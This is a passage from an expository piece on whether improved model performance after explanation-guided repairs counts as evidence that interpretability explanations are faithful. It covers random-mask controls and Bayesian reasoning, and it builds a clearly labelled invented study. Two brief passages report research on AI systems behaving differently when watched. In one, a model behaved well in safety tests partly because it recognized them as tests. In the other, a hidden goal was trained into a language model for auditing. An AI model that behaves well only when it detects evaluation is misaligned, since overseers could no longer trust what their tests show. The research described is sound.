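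### Choosing the controls

Each of the following controls tests a different rival explanation for an improvement.

| Control | Likely cause if most of the gain remains |
|---|---|
| Random masks | The general effect of adding the penalty |
| Irrelevant masks | Training the model to favor certain regions, even the wrong ones |
| Equal regularization without masks | A looser fit to the training data |
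| The same masks applied directly to the inputs | The information in the masks, with no need for an explanation |
| The same annotation time spent on labels | Additional human effort of any kind |

Random masks should cover the same amount of the input as the real ones, and preferably have similar shapes, because the amount removed or penalized can itself affect training. Researchers should also report the result without any penalty, since a real mask can look helpful only because the random one made the result worse. Regularization is equal when researchers try as many settings for the control as for their own method and choose among them with the same validation data.

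In experiments by Dembinsky and colleagues, applying the masks directly to the inputs worked better than constraining the maps, so it is the most important comparison for claims about explanations. Researchers who compare a map penalty only with training on labels could credit the explanation with a gain that the masks would have produced without it.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) included this control in *Where Not to Learn*. Their method searches for a small set of image regions that preserves the model's prediction, then penalizes the regions that fall outside a human mask. They compared it with training that uses the same masks without an explanation, based on earlier methods such as placing the object on a random background. They also checked the repaired classifiers with explanation methods not used in training, and agreement with the masks improved in most cases.

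They report better accuracy across the image classifiers they tested and for an agent that clicks on screen elements. They call the agent study preliminary because it covers 936 tasks and a single run. Comparing two uses of the same correct masks can show whether the explanation adds anything, but not whether incorrect masks would have worked as well.

*From Attribution to Action* (2025) compares its learned masks with two kinds of fixed mask and with training that has no explanation loss, but not with random masks. Both kinds of fixed mask improved performance, which the paper takes as confirmation that supervising explanations is valuable. Since random regions had produced the full gain for HINT and SCR, the comparison needs a random mask before anyone can attribute the improvement to what the masks contain.

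## When does an improved model count as evidence for the explanation?

Suppose an explanation indicates that a pneumonia classifier relies on a hospital tag. A developer repairs the classifier based on this explanation, finds that it does better on X-rays from other hospitals, and concludes that the explanation was faithful. The improvement doesn't establish this, because a model can improve even if the explanation was false. A repair based on a faithful explanation can also fail to help.

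### Improvement with a false explanation

In visual question answering, training models to rely on random regions raised accuracy about as much as training them to rely on regions that people considered important. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found something similar for edits to a language model's internal features. They kept part of each autoencoder at or near random values and trained the rest. In one version, the features' directions were frozen at random values. In another, frozen random weights determined which inputs activated each feature. In a third, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

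On a test of precise edits to the language model, these partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and fully trained ones scored 0.72. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found features the model uses. But the third version of these controls could still have learned something real. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can also reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

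### A faithful explanation that doesn't help

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show how removing a spurious feature can make a model worse. In their smallest example, a linear model has to predict y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ from the relevant features z₁ and z₂ and a spurious feature s = z₁ + αz₂, which adds no information beyond the other two. The only training example has z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2.

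Many sets of weights fit this example, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. Without s, the model puts a weight of 2 on z₁ (sum of squares 4). With s, it puts a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s (sum of squares 2). Neither model learns anything directly about z₂, which was zero in training. The table shows the results for a new example with z₁ = z₂ = 1, where the correct answer is 4.

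| | α = 2 | α = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of s | 3 | −1 |
| Prediction with s | 4 | 0 |
| Prediction without s | 2 | 2 |

An explanation that reports a weight of 1 on s is faithful in both columns. Acting on it raises the error from 0 to 2 in the first column and lowers it from 4 to 2 in the second. When α is 2, the spurious feature happens to carry the right information about z₂, so the model benefits from using it.

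Removing one spurious feature can also make a model rely more on another. If two such features both equal 1 in the training example, the model gives z₁ and each spurious feature a weight of 2/3. Removing one spurious feature raises the other's weight to 1. Khani and Liang saw this with celebrity photographs, where removing hair color made a network less robust to changes in whether the person wore earrings.

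In one set of experiments with neural networks, removing the spurious feature lowered average accuracy, and the effect on individual groups ranged from a 30% gain to a 7% loss. But the original networks' accuracy fell substantially when the researchers changed the feature in the test data, which shows that the networks relied on it. A different repair, which also used unlabeled data, stopped the networks from relying on the feature and kept average accuracy about the same. The disappointing results therefore came from the way the researchers removed the feature, and a developer who took them as evidence against the explanation would have been wrong.

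A repair can also fail because the model has another way to reach the same answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes networks in which several pathways are each sufficient for a behavior, so disabling one does not change the behavior. Or the explanation may help with only part of the repair. *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders helped researchers choose which layers of a language model to edit but did not help them filter the edits.

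### How much an improvement should change our minds

The value of an improvement as evidence depends on how likely it would have been with a false explanation. For someone who starts out undecided about whether the explanation is faithful, the probability after seeing a result is

P(faithful | result) = P(result | faithful) / [P(result | faithful) + P(result | not faithful)]

The probabilities in this table are invented:

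| Result | If faithful | If not faithful | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model improves | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| The repair beats a random-explanation control | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.88 |
| The repair does not beat the control | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| The best of ten repairs beats the control | about 1 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

An improvement alone barely changes the developer's belief in the explanation, because the model would be almost as likely to improve if the explanation were false. Beating the control is harder, even with a faithful explanation, but it is much stronger evidence because it would rarely happen if the explanation were false.

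The last row covers researchers who try ten versions of a repair and report only the best. If the explanation is false and each version has an independent 10% chance of beating the control, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. The starting belief matters too. Someone who gave the explanation only a 10% chance of being faithful, perhaps because the method had a poor record, would reach 44% after the repair beat the control once.

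Researchers can estimate these probabilities by planting shortcuts and repeating a repair with some explanations known to be right and others known to be wrong.

### Beating methods that don't use explanations

Marks, the first author of the SHIFT paper, worries that findings about a model's internals may be illusory, or true but unimportant. Marks proposes applying a finding to a task whose goal isn't explanation, such as classifying shifted data accurately, and doing better than methods that don't use explanations. An illusory finding should fail when used, and an unimportant one should make little difference.

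Marks distinguishes three kinds of demonstration:

- In a *fair fight*, every method works under the same restrictions. For SHIFT, these include having no biographies of female professors or male nurses.
- In a *no-holds-barred* comparison, competitors can use any method, including collecting or generating the missing biographies. Marks expects SHIFT to lose to this.
- A demonstration *in the wild* addresses a problem that arose in practice, not one that researchers set up.

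Marks thinks that winning a "fair fight" provides most of the evidence that an insight is real. The other two standards also depend on whether the restrictions are common in practice, which is a separate question. But the competitor must be the best existing method, even if the researchers haven't thought of it. SHIFT's original experiment, for instance, did not compare against word deletion.

Comparing methods fairly can be hard. *Pando: A Controlled Benchmark for Interpretability Methods* criticizes an earlier benchmark, AuditBench, for giving a large budget to a method without access to the model's internals while giving the sparse autoencoder's user results on only 50 fixed prompts. *Pando* gives every method the same inputs and adds the information from the explanation to them.

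Beating a strong competitor also doesn't replace the random-explanation control, since a penalty that merely regularizes the model well could beat every rival too.

In *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects*, Marks predicts that ordinary training will probably fix a fault better than explanations will if developers can readily produce and detect the fault by running the model. Explanations are likely to be more useful when the necessary data are hard to get. For example, if all the pneumonia X-rays come from one hospital and all the others from a second, getting data that separates disease from hospital might require moving sick patients between them.

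A developer in that position also has no shifted test set to check the repair with, so an explanation is hard to validate in the situation where it is most useful. Researchers can get around this by withholding shifted data they already have until the repair is finished, as Marks and colleagues did with the balanced biographies.

### Improving a metric and understanding a model

Critics reply that improving a model's score is different from understanding the model better. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger Yogesh argues that a method can raise a metric without teaching anyone how the model works, and can reveal real structure without beating a simple competitor. Yogesh worries that people will pursue the metric at the expense of understanding, because it is easier to see whether a number has gone up.

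Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the target of this criticism, includes an example that supports part of the criticism. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in safety tests partly because it recognized them as tests. When they subtracted a vector associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behavior rose from 0% to about 8%. Google DeepMind's team says the vector was highly effective even though the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model. The team also notes that it is hard in such work to verify that the changed behavior isn't a side effect of the intervention.

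But Google DeepMind's team accepts a falsifiable prediction from an explanation as the metric, not only a performance score. The team had predicted that classifiers built on a few autoencoder features would do better on shifted data because they would be more interpretable. This prediction was mostly wrong, and the team says it learned more from tests of this kind than from months of reducing the autoencoders' reconstruction error.

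When two interpretations fit the same data, an explanation needs a prediction that distinguishes them. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. One neuron makes the model use the masculine article "el" in Spanish. If the neuron responds to doctors, the model is biased, but if it responds to men, the model is translating gender correctly. Both interpretations fit the training data, so a higher score on similar sentences can't show which is right. Testing the model on female doctors or male nurses can, because the neuron should activate for female doctors if it responds to doctors, and for male nurses if it responds to men.

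Lee and colleagues want claims about models to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rate four families of methods, including sparse autoencoders and attention weights, and find that none currently meets all three standards.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, take a position closer to Marks's. They want researchers to judge explanations by the decisions and improvements they make possible, and they rate work on how precisely it specifies an action and how well the evidence supports that action. They object to comparing explanation methods only with each other, which they call "grading on a curve". They see practical success as evidence that a finding reflects the model's real behavior and isn't an artifact of the analysis.

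Orgad and colleagues list faithfulness as a separate criterion from practical benefit. To test faithfulness, a researcher intervenes on the component that the explanation identifies and checks that the predicted behavior changes while unrelated behavior does not. Separating the two criteria is sensible because a classifier's improvement on shifted data shows that the repair was useful. If the explanation also correctly predicted the outcome of an intervention, it was at least partly right.

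*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* instead puts definitions and required properties, including faithfulness, before applications. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes judging explanations by how much they could improve decisions, and cites earlier work showing that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for improving people's understanding. These positions are partly compatible, because a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool and a researcher studying how the tool works need different things from an explanation.

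### What exactly the result supports

A successful repair might support the claim that a particular classifier relied on a hospital tag in X-rays. But researchers can test that claim more directly by swapping the tags between X-rays and running the classifier again. After that test, the repair mainly adds evidence that this reliance lowered the classifier's accuracy and that researchers could reduce the reliance.

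The claim that a method reveals hospital tags in general needs more evidence. If researchers planted tags in ten classifiers, a method with a true success rate of only 74% would still reveal all ten about 5% of the time, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. Ten successes would also be evidence only about similar tags in similar classifiers.

The claim that a method is faithful in general is much harder to support, because success often depends on the case. Grad-CAM maps helped people predict how a classifier would label wolves and huskies but not foxes. The plain gradient did well at finding an ordered pair of made-up words in BERT but poorly in an LSTM.

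Korznikov and colleagues show that a method can recover some features and miss most of the others. They created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four autoencoder designs on them. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. A repair that needed only a common feature could succeed with such an autoencoder, but this would be little evidence that the autoencoder could expose a rare one.

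### When the person already knows the shortcut

A repair can't show that an explanation reveals shortcuts if the developer had to know the shortcut before making the repair. With an explanation penalty, for example, the developer masks a hospital tag they already know about, so nobody has to look at a saliency map. Even if the maps were too noisy for anyone to notice the tag, the mask, the penalty and the repaired classifier would be the same. The improvement is therefore equally likely whether or not people can find tags with these maps, so it isn't evidence either way.

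Orgad and colleagues likewise count a decision as an action only if people make it because of an explanation and would not have made it otherwise. Masking the tag doesn't meet that definition if the developer was going to do it anyway.

To test whether an explanation helps people discover a shortcut, researchers have to keep the shortcut secret from them. Google DeepMind cites an experiment in which one group of researchers trained a hidden goal into a language model and others, who did not know the goal, tried to uncover it. Marks, who took part, notes that some methods that only observed the model's behavior also worked well, so the experiment did not show that looking inside the model was the best way to find the goal.

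The choice of examples can also reveal the spurious correlation to participants. Idahl and colleagues removed every negative review containing the word "movie" from a training set, so that the word predicted a positive label. The resulting model's accuracy fell to 47.5% on test reviews containing the word, but these were less than 3.3% of all reviews. Someone who inspected 30 reviews at random would have at most a 63% chance of seeing one of them. If a study shows participants only affected reviews, they don't have to find those reviews themselves.

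### Conditions for counting an improvement

Researchers in other fields have had to guard against false findings produced by their own methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper recommends repeating an interpretability analysis on a network with random weights, and cites psychology's practice of registering predictions before collecting data.

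Together with the evidence from repairs, this suggests six conditions for treating an improved model as support for an explanation method:

1. The researchers state in advance which results would count for and against the method.
2. They verify from the model's behavior that it uses the shortcut.
3. They repeat the experiment with a control explanation.
4. They compare the method with the strongest alternative that doesn't use explanations, given the same information and time.
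5. They check the repaired model's behavior, not just its new explanations.
6. The method works for people who don't know the shortcut.

A narrow claim needs fewer of these conditions. Someone who only wants to show that a repair reduces reliance on a known tag can leave out the last one, as long as they don't also claim that the explanation could have found the tag.

An invented study of classifiers that detect diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs illustrates how the conditions might apply. One team adds a small dark notch, like a mark a camera might leave, to the edge of 90% of the diseased training photographs and 10% of the healthy ones. It also trains a clean classifier on photographs in which the notch is equally common in both classes. A second team, which doesn't know about the notch, tests whether saliency maps reveal it and then tries to repair the classifier.

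Before the experiment, the researchers register two predictions. The first is that people who see the maps will name the planted feature more often than people who don't. The second is that a repair based on the map viewers' answers will raise accuracy on shifted data by at least 5 percentage points more than the same repair with random masks.

The first team verifies the shortcut by adding the notch to 200 photographs that lack it and that the classifier labels healthy. The classifier changes its answer on 176 of them (88%), while the clean classifier does so on 6 of 200 (3%).

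The second team recruits 150 reviewers and divides them into five groups. Each reviewer inspects 40 randomly chosen photographs and writes down anything the classifier seems to use but shouldn't. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes a similar design, with separate groups for no explanations, useful explanations and "placebic" ones. The invented results are:

| Classifier | What reviewers see or use | Reviewers who name the notch |
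|---|---|---|
| With the shortcut | Real maps | 18 of 30 |
| With the shortcut | Placebo maps | 5 of 30 |
| With the shortcut | Predictions only | 4 of 30 |
| With the shortcut | A tool for editing photographs and rerunning the classifier | 9 of 30 |
| Clean | Real maps | 3 of 30 |

The real maps help reviewers more than the placebo maps do, and they cause few false alarms on the clean classifier. They also help more than the editing tool, which is the strongest alternative here because it lets reviewers test their suspicions directly.

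The second team then masks the region that reviewers most often marked and retrains the classifier with an explanation penalty. Accuracy on a shifted test set rises from 71% to 84%. With random masks of the same size and shape, it reaches 74%, so both registered predictions hold. The first team then adds the notch to 200 photographs again. The classifier retrained with the reviewers' mask changes its answer on 9% of them, compared with 80% for the one retrained with random masks.

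The team also tries covering the marked region in every photograph and retraining without a penalty, which gives 85%. The maps helped people find the notch, but the explanation penalty was no better than this simpler repair, which used the same mask.

Finally, the researchers repeat the search with a new shortcut, making the diseased photographs slightly brighter overall. This time 5 of 30 reviewers name the brightness with real maps and 5 of 30 with placebo maps. The study therefore supports using the maps to look for small marks that classifiers like this one rely on, but gives no reason to use them to find a cue that covers the whole image.
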